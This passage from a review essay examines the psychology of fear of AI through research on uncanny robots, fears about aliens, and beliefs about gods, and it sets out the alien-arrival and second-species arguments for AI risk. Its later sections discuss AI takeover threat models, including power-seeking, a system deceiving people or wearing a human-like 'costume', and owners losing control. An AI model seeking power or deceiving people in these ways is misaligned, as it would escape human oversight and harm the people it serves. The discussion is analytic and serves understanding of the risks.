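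Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring Human-Machine Distinctions*, applied this to social robots. They cite an earlier study in which 900 Japanese respondents commented on videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations. Many feared that such robots would threaten human relationships, human identity or humanity in general. Many also feared that someone would use the robots for evil, which is a fear of other people.

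In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in three studies with 55, 60 and 67 students, most of them women aged about 19. Each student rated pictures of twelve robots. Four were plainly mechanical, four were humanoids with a head and limbs but no hair or skin, and four were androids that were hard to tell from people. The students rated how easily they could mistake each robot for a real person, how much it made them wonder what separates robots from humans, and how much damage it could do to "humans and their identity", for instance by harming relations between people.

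The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable. In all three studies, how far the robots blurred the human-machine line accounted statistically for the whole effect of robot type on perceived damage. Human-like appearance in turn accounted for the blurring, except when students compared mechanical robots with humanoids in the last study, which used new pictures.

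Perceived mind had a less consistent role. Six comparisons per study tested whether agency or experience explained the blurring. One was significant in the second study and three were in the third. However, students who saw more mind in a robot also tended to expect more damage from it. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.13 to 0.49, and seven were statistically significant. Agency and experience predicted expected damage about equally well, so experience did not have the large advantage it had in Gray and Wegner's studies, where participants reported unease instead of judging damage.

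These results support the distinctiveness account, but a mediation analysis cannot prove that the blurring caused the perceived damage. The same students answered both sets of questions about the same pictures, and the questions overlap. Wondering what still separates humans from robots is already close to saying that robots threaten human identity. The damage the students had in mind was also very different from a takeover, since a perfect android companion could make people lonelier, or less sure of what is special about them, without gaining power over anyone.

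### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied something closer to the fear of takeover. They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. Some viewers learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while others learned that the robots could only follow commands. The researchers then measured identity threat, which covers human uniqueness, and what they called realistic threat, which covers jobs, resources and safety.

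Viewers who believed the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as more threatening, both to people's material interests (realistic threat) and to human uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain these reactions, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor. People who worry about disobedient machines therefore seem to worry mostly about material losses, as they might with a hostile army, and somewhat less about human uniqueness.

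This experiment varied something like agency, but not the robots' feelings. Agency hardly mattered in the supercomputer study, but it mattered here, probably because it included the ability to ignore orders. The design does not separate acting independently from being able to ignore orders, so a robot that acted on its own but always obeyed might not have alarmed people. The realistic-threat measure also combines threats to jobs and safety, so a person afraid of unemployment and a person afraid of being killed could get similar scores.

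A robot's abilities, as well as its autonomy, may affect how threatening it seems. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues showed people a video of an android or a less human-looking humanoid. When viewers were told that the robot could outperform humans on physical and mental tasks, the android made robots seem more threatening than the humanoid did. When they were told nothing about its abilities, appearance made no significant difference. The students in Müller's study reacted to appearance without being told about abilities, but they rated all the types of robot one after another, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. Human-like robots seem most threatening when people also believe the robots are better than they are at things they care about.

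### Eeriness and fear of domination

Very few of these studies included questions about both eeriness and domination. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) came close in *Mind-Reading Machines*, which described robots that detect what is in a person's mind rather than having minds themselves. In one version of the text, the robot's sensors could detect people's thoughts, such as which actions they wished to take. In another, the sensors could detect their feelings. A control version described a robot with the same sensors but neither ability.

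A sample of 335 Americans rated the thought-reading robot 4.01 for eeriness on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.37 for the emotion-reading robot (d = 0.35) and 3.50 for the control. The difference between the thought-reading and emotion-reading robots was almost the same in a second sample of 536 (d = 0.37). This reverses the usual pattern, in which people find a machine's feelings eerier than its thoughts. The researchers suggest that people are used to others noticing their emotions and have learned to manage what they show, but have never had to hide their thoughts from a listener who can detect them directly.

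In the first of these samples, the researchers also measured concerns about human identity with five statements, including "humans will be dominated by this robot before long". Average scores were 3.05 for the thought-reading robot, 2.73 for the emotion-reading one and 3.00 for the control, and these differences were not statistically significant. People could therefore find a robot distinctly creepier without worrying much more that it would dominate them. But the domination statement was only one of the five, and the scores differed slightly in the same direction as the eeriness ratings, so the researchers could have missed a small connection.

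Other results suggest some connection. In the 2024 experiments on Ellix, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots also reported more eeriness, with correlations of 0.43 in the German-speaking sample and 0.53 in the American one. One of the questionnaire's fourteen statements is that robots will dominate society in the future. People who expect this may find a thinking robot creepier as a result, or they may simply dislike robots and agree with every negative statement about them.

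Malice also makes machines seem uncanny, as it does people. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) compared robots and humans that either attacked an elderly man or tried to help him. The harmful robot scored 4.18 for uncanniness and the helpful one 2.84, while the harmful human scored 4.87 and the helpful one 2.47. Whether the agent was a robot or a human made no significant difference.

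Swiderska and Küster's experiments also bear on how people imagine a hostile AI. Participants attributed less mind to robots that harmed someone on purpose than to robots that tried to help or did harm by accident. In a text study with 125 participants, people saw less agency and consciousness in a caregiver robot that attacked a man than in one that failed to support him as he fell. The researchers compare this to dehumanisation, in which people deny human qualities to wrongdoers. The result counts against the idea, drawn earlier from studies of marbles and electric shocks, that people see more mind in whatever threatens them. They may instead see a robot that does something terrible as a mindless machine.

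### Chatbots and real encounters

Most current AI systems have no face, but Gray and Wegner predicted in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might still be unnerving. Their theory implies that the reaction would depend on whether people believed the emotions were real, and recent ratings suggest that most people do not believe they are.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each person rated the capacities of half of them from 0 to 100, after seeing a picture and a short description of each. The AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for agency and between 5 and 17 for experience, while the adult human scored 94 and 97. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's.

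If perceived experience causes eeriness, most people should find ChatGPT hardly eerie. Yet large minorities of Americans told YouGov in 2023 and 2025 that they were worried about AI ending humanity, which suggests that their concern comes mostly from something other than eeriness. The shift in Americans' metaphors for AI supports this, since the metaphors became warmer as they became more human-like, whereas an uncanny valley effect would probably have increased discomfort. But Ladak and colleagues did not measure eeriness. They also cite a survey in which 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient, and those people may find it much eerier than others do.

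A chatbot that sounds like a friend can also be unsettling for the opposite reason. People may start to expect of it what they expect of humans, and then remember that it probably feels nothing. It would then resemble the man in Gray and Wegner's study who could not feel pain or fear, whom participants found eerier than a normal man. This possibility is inferred from results about people, so it would need to be tested with chatbots.

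Ladak and colleagues also made a rare direct comparison between AI and another powerful agent, a corporation. Their participants saw much less agency in every AI system than in the corporation. They rated AgentGPT, a program for carrying out tasks on its own, as having about as much agency as a chicken. The study appeared well before the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, after which people might think such systems are more capable of planning.

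People can react differently to a machine once they encounter it directly. Müller and colleagues suggest that their students may have been unable to imagine that the robots in the pictures had minds, and that a real encounter would change first impressions. Ladak and colleagues describe research in which people rated ChatGPT higher for both agency and experience after seeing just three short prompts with its replies. But meeting a machine does not necessarily make its autonomy more alarming. When Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025) had people interact with a Pepper robot that seemed either more or less autonomous, the difference affected how sincere they thought it was but no other aspect of their trust. Pepper could not harm anyone, so the result may not apply to a system that controls something important.

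### The eerie machine and the dangerous one

Two of the 14 AI systems that Ladak and colleagues studied show how widely a system's eeriness and its danger might differ. Jennie, a robotic puppy that responds to touch with lifelike movements and sounds, had the highest score for experience and the lowest for agency. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest score for agency. Participants read that it could negotiate, cooperate and deceive.

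If people are unnerved by machines that seem to feel, a much more convincing Jennie should disturb them sooner than a much more capable Cicero. They may still find a robotic puppy charming, whatever they think it feels. But a system that took control from humans would need to plan, persuade and deceive, and it would not need to feel anything. A person who relied on eeriness as a warning could therefore worry about Jennie and overlook Cicero.

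People do react to agency, as the experiment with videos of disobedient robots shows, but the viewers had been told that the robots could ignore commands. A machine that planned well but had no face and claimed no feelings might give people little reason for unease until they learned what it could do.

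## Fear of aliens, and the comparison of AI with an alien arrival

Nobody has met an extraterrestrial or an AI system far more capable than people, so fear of either depends on imagination, whereas people can look at a robot or type to a chatbot before deciding whether it frightens them. This makes aliens a natural comparison for advanced AI. Some writers on AI risk argue that people would be alarmed to learn that a superior alien civilisation was on its way, so they should be alarmed about advanced AI too.

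### How people imagine aliens

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward reported asking people to invent animals for a distant planet. Their creatures still had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when he told them to use their wildest imagination. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking* (1997), Ward and Sifonis asked some participants for creatures wildly different from Earth animals, but these creatures also had symmetry, sense organs and limbs.

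Ward thinks people do this because altering a familiar example is the easiest way to invent something. In a later experiment, 45 of 71 students said that particular Earth animals had influenced their creature. Students cited science fiction and similar influences in only 19% of their accounts, so films do not seem to be the main source. In *Creative Cognition*, Birdsell found the same reliance on existing knowledge with a similar drawing task. However, part of the effect may come from the task itself. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises the objection that such experiments prompt people to think of familiar examples, and a request for an "animal" does already suggest legs and eyes.

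These participants drew only bodies. The nearest evidence about minds is that people give an imagined alien a more human shape when they learn that it is intelligent. If they treat its motives in the same way, then most of the "alien" minds that people fear are modelled on human or animal minds. Popular fiction fits this inference well. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) points out that hostile aliens in fiction want to abduct, kill or enslave people and plunder the planet, which is what people fear from other human groups. The article uses this as part of its argument that the fear of AI is a form of othering.

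Fears modelled on human behaviour are not necessarily mistaken. The physicist Stephen Hawking cited human behaviour when he warned against trying to contact aliens. According to Preposterous Universe's *Hawking* (2010), a blog post about the warning, he compared an alien visit to Columbus's landing in America, which went badly for the Native Americans. He added that people need only look at themselves to see how intelligent life might become something they would not want to meet. Human history shows that this can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often, because it is the record of a single intelligent species.

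### Microbes, signals and visitors

The discovery of alien life could mean bacteria in a rock, a radio signal from a distant star, or a fleet approaching Earth. Only the fleet could soon overpower humans, but the most careful research is about the discovery of bacteria.

Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018), in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, asked about 500 Americans to imagine that scientists had just found microbes beyond Earth and to describe how they would react. Software counted the words that expressed positive or negative feeling. On average, 5.1% of the words in each answer were positive and 1.3% negative, and words about reward far outnumbered words about risk. Participants expected humanity as a whole to react less positively than they would themselves, and their answers about humanity averaged 3.8% positive words and 3.0% negative.

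One result seemed to conflict with the rest of the study. Participants rated how concerned they would be about risks and how excited they would be about rewards. The averages were 4.00 for concern and 2.52 for excitement, and Kwon and colleagues concluded that participants saw more risk than reward. But the paper describes 1 as "strongly agree" and 7 as "strongly disagree", which would mean that people were more excited than concerned. That reading would fit the study's other results. However, people who were keener to avoid disease scored higher on the concern item, which makes more sense if high scores meant more concern. The ratings are therefore hard to use as evidence for either side.

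Another of their experiments compared reactions to the discovery of life and to its creation by scientists. About 250 people read a real 1996 newspaper article about possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite, and about 250 others read one from 2010 about a synthetic cell. Both groups responded mostly positively, but negative words made up 2.0% of the average response to the synthetic cell, compared with 0.5% for the Martian fossils. Words about risk were also more common in responses to the synthetic cell.

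This could mean that people are less comfortable with new life when humans have created it, which would matter for AI. But the evidence is weak. The difference in how far positive words outweighed negative ones was only borderline significant, and the balance of reward and risk words did not differ reliably. People may also have reacted differently because the cell was alive and the fossils were long dead.

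Polls about proof that aliens exist, without any visit, also find little fear. In a Talker Research survey of 2,000 Americans, described in VICE's *Gen Z Is Becoming More Convinced Aliens Are Real*, 38% said they would react to confirmation with curiosity and 17% with fear. Britons tend to say that such proof would not bother them, according to YouGov's *Do Britons believe in alien life?* But YouGov's *Half of Britons think aliens exist* found that more of them wanted humans to try to stay undiscovered than to make contact.

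Opinion is much more divided about an actual encounter. The table shows what 1,105 adult US citizens expected of aliens in April 2026, according to YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026). "Likely" combines the answers "very likely" and "somewhat likely."

| If humans encountered aliens, they would… | Likely | Not likely | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be far more technologically advanced | 65% | 13% | 22% |
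| Introduce new diseases | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Be able to communicate with humans | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Come in peace | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| Unintentionally harm or kill humans | 41% | 21% | 39% |
| Be hostile | 36% | 24% | 39% |
| Want to settle on Earth | 30% | 35% | 34% |

In April 2026, slightly more Americans expected aliens to be peaceful than hostile, and about two in five were unsure about each. An earlier poll, YouGov's *UFOs and Aliens poll results*, had found 41% for both. Americans in the 2026 poll were also at least as likely to expect accidental harm as deliberate harm, and more than half expected new diseases. Many of them seem to think aliens could be dangerous without being hostile.

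25% expected a visit to have a negative effect on civilisation overall and 14% a positive one, while the rest said neither or were unsure. In November 2025 the figures had been 29% and 14%. YouGov's *Half of Americans believe aliens have visited Earth* adds that 43% of those who thought aliens had never visited expected a visit to do harm, compared with 22% of those who thought they had visited. Perhaps people who believe in past visits are reassured that nothing terrible followed. Or people who like the idea of aliens may be more willing to believe both that aliens have visited and that they mean well.

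People express still less alarm when asked about unidentified flying objects (UFOs). Pew Research Center (2021) found that 10% of Americans saw UFOs as a major threat to national security. When asked for their best guess, 7% called them unfriendly, 17% friendly and 74% neither. The pattern was the same among the half of Americans who thought that military sightings were probably or definitely evidence of intelligent life elsewhere, so the "neither" answers did not come only from people who think UFOs are something ordinary, such as balloons.

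Few of these polls asked people how they would feel. CBS News and YouGov did in a June 2026 survey of 2,023 American adults. Respondents said they would be more curious than scared about meeting alien visitors, but also more nervous than calm. These answers suggest less fear than the 2023 finding that 25% of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, but the word "invasion" implies that the aliens are hostile.

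### Whether AI replaced aliens as the leading fear

Quartz's *AIs have replaced aliens as our greatest world-destroying fear* (2018) argues that people who once worried about invaders from space now worry about technology built on Earth. Its evidence comes from films, television and news, including the muted public reaction to a report on a secret Pentagon UFO programme. It cites no polls or other data on what people feared.

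Frightening machines and frightening aliens both appeared in films for decades, which does not fit well with the idea that fear of one replaced fear of the other. The article's examples of the public's love affair with aliens include *E.T.* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, whose visitors are benign. It traces anxiety about sentient machines to *Blade Runner* in 1982, but later discusses HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, released in 1968.

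Polls support the more modest claim that AI ranks above an alien invasion. It was slightly ahead in YouGov's British poll of 2016, before the article appeared, and has been well ahead in American polls since 2023. But the article offers no evidence that aliens once led, as "replaced" implies, and "greatest" is wrong because nuclear weapons have ranked far above both. The article itself concludes that humans are their own worst enemies.

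### The argument from an alien arrival

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known comparison of AI with an alien arrival. In a 2014 article in The Independent, he, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that the aliens should call when they got here and that the lights would be on. They said this was more or less what was happening with AI.

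Russell retold the example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), this time as an exchange of emails. The aliens warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. According to the Time article *Stuart Russell*, they receive an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a much more capable civilisation announced that it would reach Earth within decades, people should be alarmed.
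2. Advanced AI would resemble that arrival in the respects that make alarm reasonable.
3. So people should be alarmed about advanced AI.

The first step is about how people should react, so polls cannot settle it. But many Americans tell pollsters they expect alien visitors to come in peace, so the step is less obvious than it sounds in the story. A supporter can answer that alarm is reasonable even if the visitors are probably friendly, because people could not stop them if they were hostile. Someone who thought there was a one-in-three chance of hostility would still want to prepare.

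The first step does not require the aliens to be cruel either. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) reprints a passage in which Hawking says that the real risk from AI is competence rather than malice. He compares people to ants in a valley that engineers, who have nothing against ants, are about to flood for a hydroelectric project. This makes the argument less dependent on aliens having human motives, such as enjoyment of conquest. It still requires them to have large aims that conflict with people's survival or freedom, and to care too little about people to change their plans.

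The automatic reply in Russell's emails is absurd because nobody is preparing. It would be just as absurd if the visitors turned out to be kind, since somebody would still have to think about diseases, language and where they would land. A reader could therefore accept that AI calls for serious preparation without expecting a takeover. Someone arguing for fear in particular has to show that the arrival would probably be dangerous, or that even a small chance of danger is enough to justify fear.

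### The second species argument

A related argument compares AI to a new species instead of an alien fleet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it the most succinct argument for AI risk. Its premise is that artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. Its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith also phrases the argument as advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He describes its logic as very far from airtight and offers it to prompt an intuition.

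Russell makes a similar comparison with gorillas in *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and gorillas' survival now depends largely on human decisions. He calls the question of whether people could keep control in a world with far more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem". This comparison is better than the alien one in that it refers to something that happened and the newcomers came from the older species instead of from space. It also applies when the weaker species survives, so it suits the fear of takeover better than the fear of extinction.

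The link between intelligence and power is less clear than the comparison with gorillas suggests. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists several objections to the idea that greater intelligence brings power. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but they do not dominate moths in any obvious sense. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. Humans may also owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, the ability to store knowledge and pass it on.

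The elephants and the calculator show that intelligence alone does not bring power, and that a newcomer's particular abilities matter. The point about culture is less reassuring, because although a lone human baby raised by gorillas would not take over the forest, an AI system trained on human writing starts with much of what human culture has stored and can share what it learns with copies of itself.

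*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often settled into arrangements that were not catastrophic for either side, and that there is no reason to expect worse odds with AI. Such arrangements are common, which is evidence against the view that conflicting goals lead directly to extermination. But stable arrangements are easiest to explain when each side can hurt the other. In the second species argument, one side is much more powerful, and the weaker side may survive only on the stronger side's terms, as gorillas do with humans.

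The comparisons with aliens and gorillas don't explain why an AI system would want power over people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tries to explain this with a longer argument in six premises. He starts from a similar picture, in which creating agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. He then proposes that agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power as a means to those objectives, whatever they were. The analogy makes the danger easy to picture, but most of the case for expecting it depends on this claim about seeking power.

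### How AI differs from an alien arrival

The two cases could overlap. Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that researchers have neglected the possible threat to humanity from an alien AI. But the AI in Russell's example comes from Earth, which makes it different from an alien fleet in several ways. Some of these differences would make AI less dangerous, while others would mainly make it less alarming.

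Carlsmith himself raises the most important difference between AI and aliens, which is that "we get to build the aliens in question". Developers choose what they train a system to do, whereas nobody on Earth would have chosen the aims of an alien fleet. Developers can also test a system before release, or decide not to build it. If they can reliably give it the aims they want, the danger is much smaller. If they can't, having built it gives them little protection, just as gorillas gained nothing from sharing ancestors with humans. People may still feel safer with something humans made, although the reactions to the synthetic cell suggest the opposite.

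AI systems also learn from human writing, so they can talk to people and know a great deal about what people value. By contrast, fewer than half of Americans expect to be able to communicate with aliens. Knowing what people value could prevent the kind of harm that Hawking described, since many accidents happen because one party doesn't know what matters to the other. But Hawking's engineers could know everything about ants and still flood the valley. Knowledge of human values makes a system safer only if the system also acts on those values, and the same knowledge would help a hostile system deceive people.

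Carlsmith worries that people will see AI systems as more human than they are, because developers train the systems to seem human-like and the systems may also have their own reasons to appear so. He compares the situation with the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska before one killed him and his girlfriend. A man who helped to clean up the site said that Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith writes that with AI, the machines will wear the human costumes. A friendly voice can therefore make people less alarmed without making the system less dangerous. Carlsmith does not conclude that such systems are only a threat, and he hopes that people will also meet new minds with curiosity and care.

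The aliens in Russell's emails send a single warning and then appear. AI has arrived as a series of products, each usually somewhat more capable than the last, so developers and governments can study the failures of weaker systems before stronger ones exist. This reduces danger if the stronger systems fail in similar ways and somebody acts on what is learned. It would help much less if capabilities jumped suddenly, which Carlsmith calls worryingly plausible.

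A gradual arrival can also reduce alarm for the worse reason that people get used to it. Americans' metaphors for AI grew warmer between 2023 and 2024, when ordinary use gave them few reasons to think about a takeover. Customers abandon products that visibly misbehave, which gives companies a reason to fix those faults, but commercial pressure also rewards a pleasant manner and an early release. A series of products has no single arrival date, so there may never be a day when everybody agrees that it is time to prepare.

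The last difference is that AI already has owners and users. An alien fleet would bring its own weapons and sources of energy, whereas today's AI systems run on computers that companies own, under laws that governments can change, and need people to supply the electricity and repair the machines. As long as that remains true, someone can switch them off, which reduces the danger. But according to the 2014 article in The Independent, the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects depend on whether anyone can. Ownership therefore offers little reassurance to people who fear that the owners will lose control.

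AI also brings problems that an alien fleet would not. Its owners can use it to dominate other people. More Americans fear this than fear harm by autonomous systems, according to Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026. Owners who earn money from an AI system and users who rely on it may also be reluctant to switch it off, whereas nobody's income would depend on an alien fleet's arrival.

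## Fear of gods, and why great power is not always feared

An alien fleet would be alarming partly because people could not stop it if it turned out to be hostile. In the major monotheistic religions, God is all-powerful and all-knowing, so believers could not stop him either, yet many love him and ask him for help. Great power is therefore not enough to make people afraid, and some other belief about God must reduce the fear.

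Trust in God does not entirely remove the fear of him. Judaism, Christianity and Islam all teach the fear of God, although the phrase often means reverence more than dread. People also get angry with God, often enough that psychologists have a questionnaire about it. But trust in God may be one reason why fewer Americans told YouGov they were concerned about an "act of God" ending humanity than said they thought it was likely.

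### What might make a god less frightening

The simplest explanation for why believers do not fear God's power is that they think he is good and do not expect him to misuse it. Homer's characters cannot assume this about their gods, who help their favourites and ruin people over slights, so they sacrifice to them much as they might bring gifts to a dangerous king. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and ruin his health to test him, and never tells Job why. At one point Job says he is terrified of God, who seems to do whatever he likes.

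A god's goodness may not reassure every believer, because a perfectly just god might punish them. A known code of conduct could help by telling people how to stay safe, but only if obeying it protects them. John Calvin taught that God had already chosen whom to save, so obeying God's rules could not change anyone's fate. Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) that this doctrine left believers lonely and anxious, searching their lives for signs that God had chosen them. A code also doesn't protect people from a capricious god, who may punish them for keeping it.

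Legitimate authority seems to do less to reduce fear. Many believers hold that God has a right to rule because he made the world, but Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that this right comes from God's irresistible power, citing Job as an example. On Hobbes's view, the right is no reassurance, since any sufficiently powerful agent would have it. Even on the more common view, people can accept an authority as legitimate and still fear it, as a defendant can accept a court's right to sentence him and still dread the sentence.

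Believers may also feel that they know God personally through prayer. If this explains why they don't fear him, they might become afraid when he seems silent. Mother Teresa's letters, published in 2007, describe decades in which she felt that God was absent, yet she wrote more about loneliness and pain than about danger, and she continued her work. Her case suggests that trust can outlast the feeling of a relationship, though she was unusual and most believers might respond differently.

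Finally, people might stop fearing a power because they think resistance is pointless. Ancient sources credit the Stoics with comparing a person to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can run along willingly or be dragged. But the Stoics also believed that a rational and good providence steered the cart. Someone who thought a cruel or careless god was steering would have no reason to feel calm. A prisoner awaiting execution can know that escape is impossible and still be terrified.

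People in these cases seem to be reassured mainly by their belief that the power over them is good. A code reassures them if they trust the god to honour it, and submission is easier if they think a good power controls events. These cases come from texts and individual lives, so they show which combinations of belief make sense, but not how common each one is.

There is only weak direct evidence that belief in a protective God makes people less afraid of danger. In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported nine studies in which reminders of God made people more willing to take risks, apparently because they expected divine protection. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two close repetitions of those studies, with 1,104 participants in total, and neither reproduced the effect. A brief reminder of God does not seem to make people bolder, though belief in divine protection may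 still comfort them over a lifetime.

### God as the one who acts

Americans in the 2007 survey of perceived minds saw God as able to act but hardly able to feel, which is odd if goodness reassures believers. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner tried to explain this in *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010). They argue that people understand a moral event as involving an agent, who does good or harm, and a patient, who receives it. According to their theory of moral typecasting, people tend to fix others in one of these roles. They then find it harder to think of an agent as vulnerable and are less inclined to hold a victim responsible for anything.

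God is an extreme case, because he can help or harm anyone and nobody can do either to him. Gray and Wegner call him the ultimate moral agent, and typecasting would lead people to see him as having little ability to feel pain. The theory also predicts that people who see suffering will look for an agent, and will turn to God when no human fits. In one of their experiments, people read about water from a dam flooding a valley where a family was picnicking. Either the family drowned or only their lunch was ruined, and the story either blamed a dam worker or didn't. Participants attributed the flood to God most when the family died and no human was responsible.

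Gray and Wegner also found that belief in God was stronger in American states where people suffered more, but this is weaker evidence because states differ in many other ways. Their theory also doesn't fit Christianity easily, since the Christian God suffered on a cross. The 2007 survey covered God but not Jesus, and its experience scale included hunger and physical pain. A being without a body would score low on those items even if people thought it felt love or anger.

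Typecasting cannot explain why believers trust God. If a being cannot suffer, people cannot deter it by threatening to hurt it, and it may seem less likely to understand their pain. Both points would also apply to a very powerful machine without feelings. If believers fear God less than these points suggest, it is probably because they think he loves them, even when they find it hard to imagine what he feels.

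### Gods who watch and punish

Some researchers think fear of gods has been useful. In *Big Gods* (2013), the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argues that belief in powerful gods who watch people and punish wrongdoing helped large groups of strangers cooperate. People behave better when they think someone is watching, and a god can watch when no neighbour is around. In *God Is Watching You* (2016), Dominic Johnson puts more weight on the benefit to individuals, arguing that fear of divine punishment stopped people from doing selfish things that their neighbours would have discovered and punished.

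Purzycki and colleagues tested part of this idea in a 2016 study of 591 people in eight communities around the world. Participants privately divided coins between other people, using a procedure that let them cheat undetected. Those who thought their god knew more about human behaviour and punished it more gave more coins to distant strangers of the same religion. The result fits Norenzayan's theory, but the researchers did not assign people their beliefs, so some other difference between participants may explain it.

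The main dispute is whether such gods helped large societies develop or appeared after them. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse et al., 2019) used records of 414 past societies and concluded that the gods usually came later. Critics led by Bret Beheim then showed that the analysis had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. Correcting this overturned the conclusion, and Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. The team's later analyses again found little sign that moralising gods drove the growth of societies, but scholars still disagree about how to interpret the gaps in the record.

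Whoever is right about history, people can both fear and trust a punishing god. They fear what he will do if they misbehave but trust him not to punish the innocent, so good behaviour offers some safety. An AI takeover is usually more like Hawking's flooded anthill, where the ants could not have saved themselves by behaving well.

*Prompts and Prayers*, a chapter by Chereș, Groza and colleagues on religious ideas about AI, mentions a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk, in which a future AI tortures everyone who did not help to create it. This AI resembles a punishing god. People could escape torture by serving it, so the threat could make them obey without trusting it. They would have no reason to love it, because the only behaviour it rewards is help in creating it.

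### Whether people link AI with gods

Two small French experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether people think of AI as they think of gods. Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, started from the idea that people understand unfamiliar things through things they already know, and that AI and gods both have great power and inspire a mixture of fear and attraction.

In the first experiment, 76 psychology students, mostly women and on average 19 years old, answered an online questionnaire about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The researchers had adapted it from a scale of attitudes to God. Six items measured positive attitudes, such as whether the student could trust the entity to protect and take care of them. Four measured anger and disappointment, such as whether the student could see the entity as bad. Students answered from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely").

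Spatola and Urbanska then used cluster analysis, which groups things according to how similarly people rate them. AI and robots formed a close pair, and gods grouped with them rather than with humans and animals. But the link between attitudes to gods and attitudes to machines was much stronger for negative attitudes (B = 0.61) than for positive ones (B = 0.17). Students who were angrier or more disappointed with gods tended to feel the same about machines, whereas those who trusted gods were only slightly more likely to trust machines. This gives little support to the idea that people would trust a powerful machine as they trust God.

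The second experiment looked for a link in memory. The researchers showed 49 people in France strings of letters and asked them to decide as quickly as possible whether each was a real word. Twelve were religious words, such as "sanctuary", 12 were neutral words, such as "silhouette", and 24 were not words. Before each string, a term for gods, artificial entities, natural entities or something unrelated appeared for a quarter of a second between two rows of symbols. If two ideas are connected in memory, seeing the first usually helps people recognise the second.

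| What appeared first | Average time for neutral words | Average time for religious words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 662 ms | 603 ms | 59 ms |
| Artificial entities | 652 ms | 593 ms | 59 ms |
| Natural entities | 653 ms | 645 ms | 8 ms |
| Unrelated term | 662 ms | 660 ms | 2 ms |

The term for artificial entities sped up recognition of religious words as much as the term for gods did, while the other two terms had no reliable effect. A match this exact is partly luck in a sample of 49. The experiment also shows only that people connect the two ideas. They could have learned the connection from films and articles that describe AI in religious language, without believing any of it.

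Spatola and Urbanska suggest another explanation, which is that people may associate gods with machines simply because neither is human or natural. They acknowledge that they did not test whether mixed feelings of fear and attraction caused the association, that their questionnaire was designed for gods, and that their participants were mostly young. The work appeared before ChatGPT, and they predicted that the association would weaken as people learned more about AI.

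Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, cite a finding that people saw a level of agency in Google matched only by Christians' ideas of God. They also analysed surveys of about two million people in 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, and found that religiosity fell by roughly 3% per decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in those with few. They argue that people turn to gods partly for help with problems that humans cannot solve, and may need gods less when machines seem able to help. The researchers accounted for wealth and some other technologies, but countries with many robots may also differ in ways they did not measure.

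### Religious belief and trust in AI

If people think of AI as godlike, thinking about God might make them more willing to rely on it. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants that seemed to support this. People who had been thinking about God were more open to AI recommendations about films, food, investments and dental treatment.

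They proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and reduces their reliance on human advice. This explanation did not depend on AI resembling God. One experiment tested whether the effect occurred instead because God and AI both seem mysterious, and found no support for that. They also reported a consistent pattern in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use automated financial advisers.

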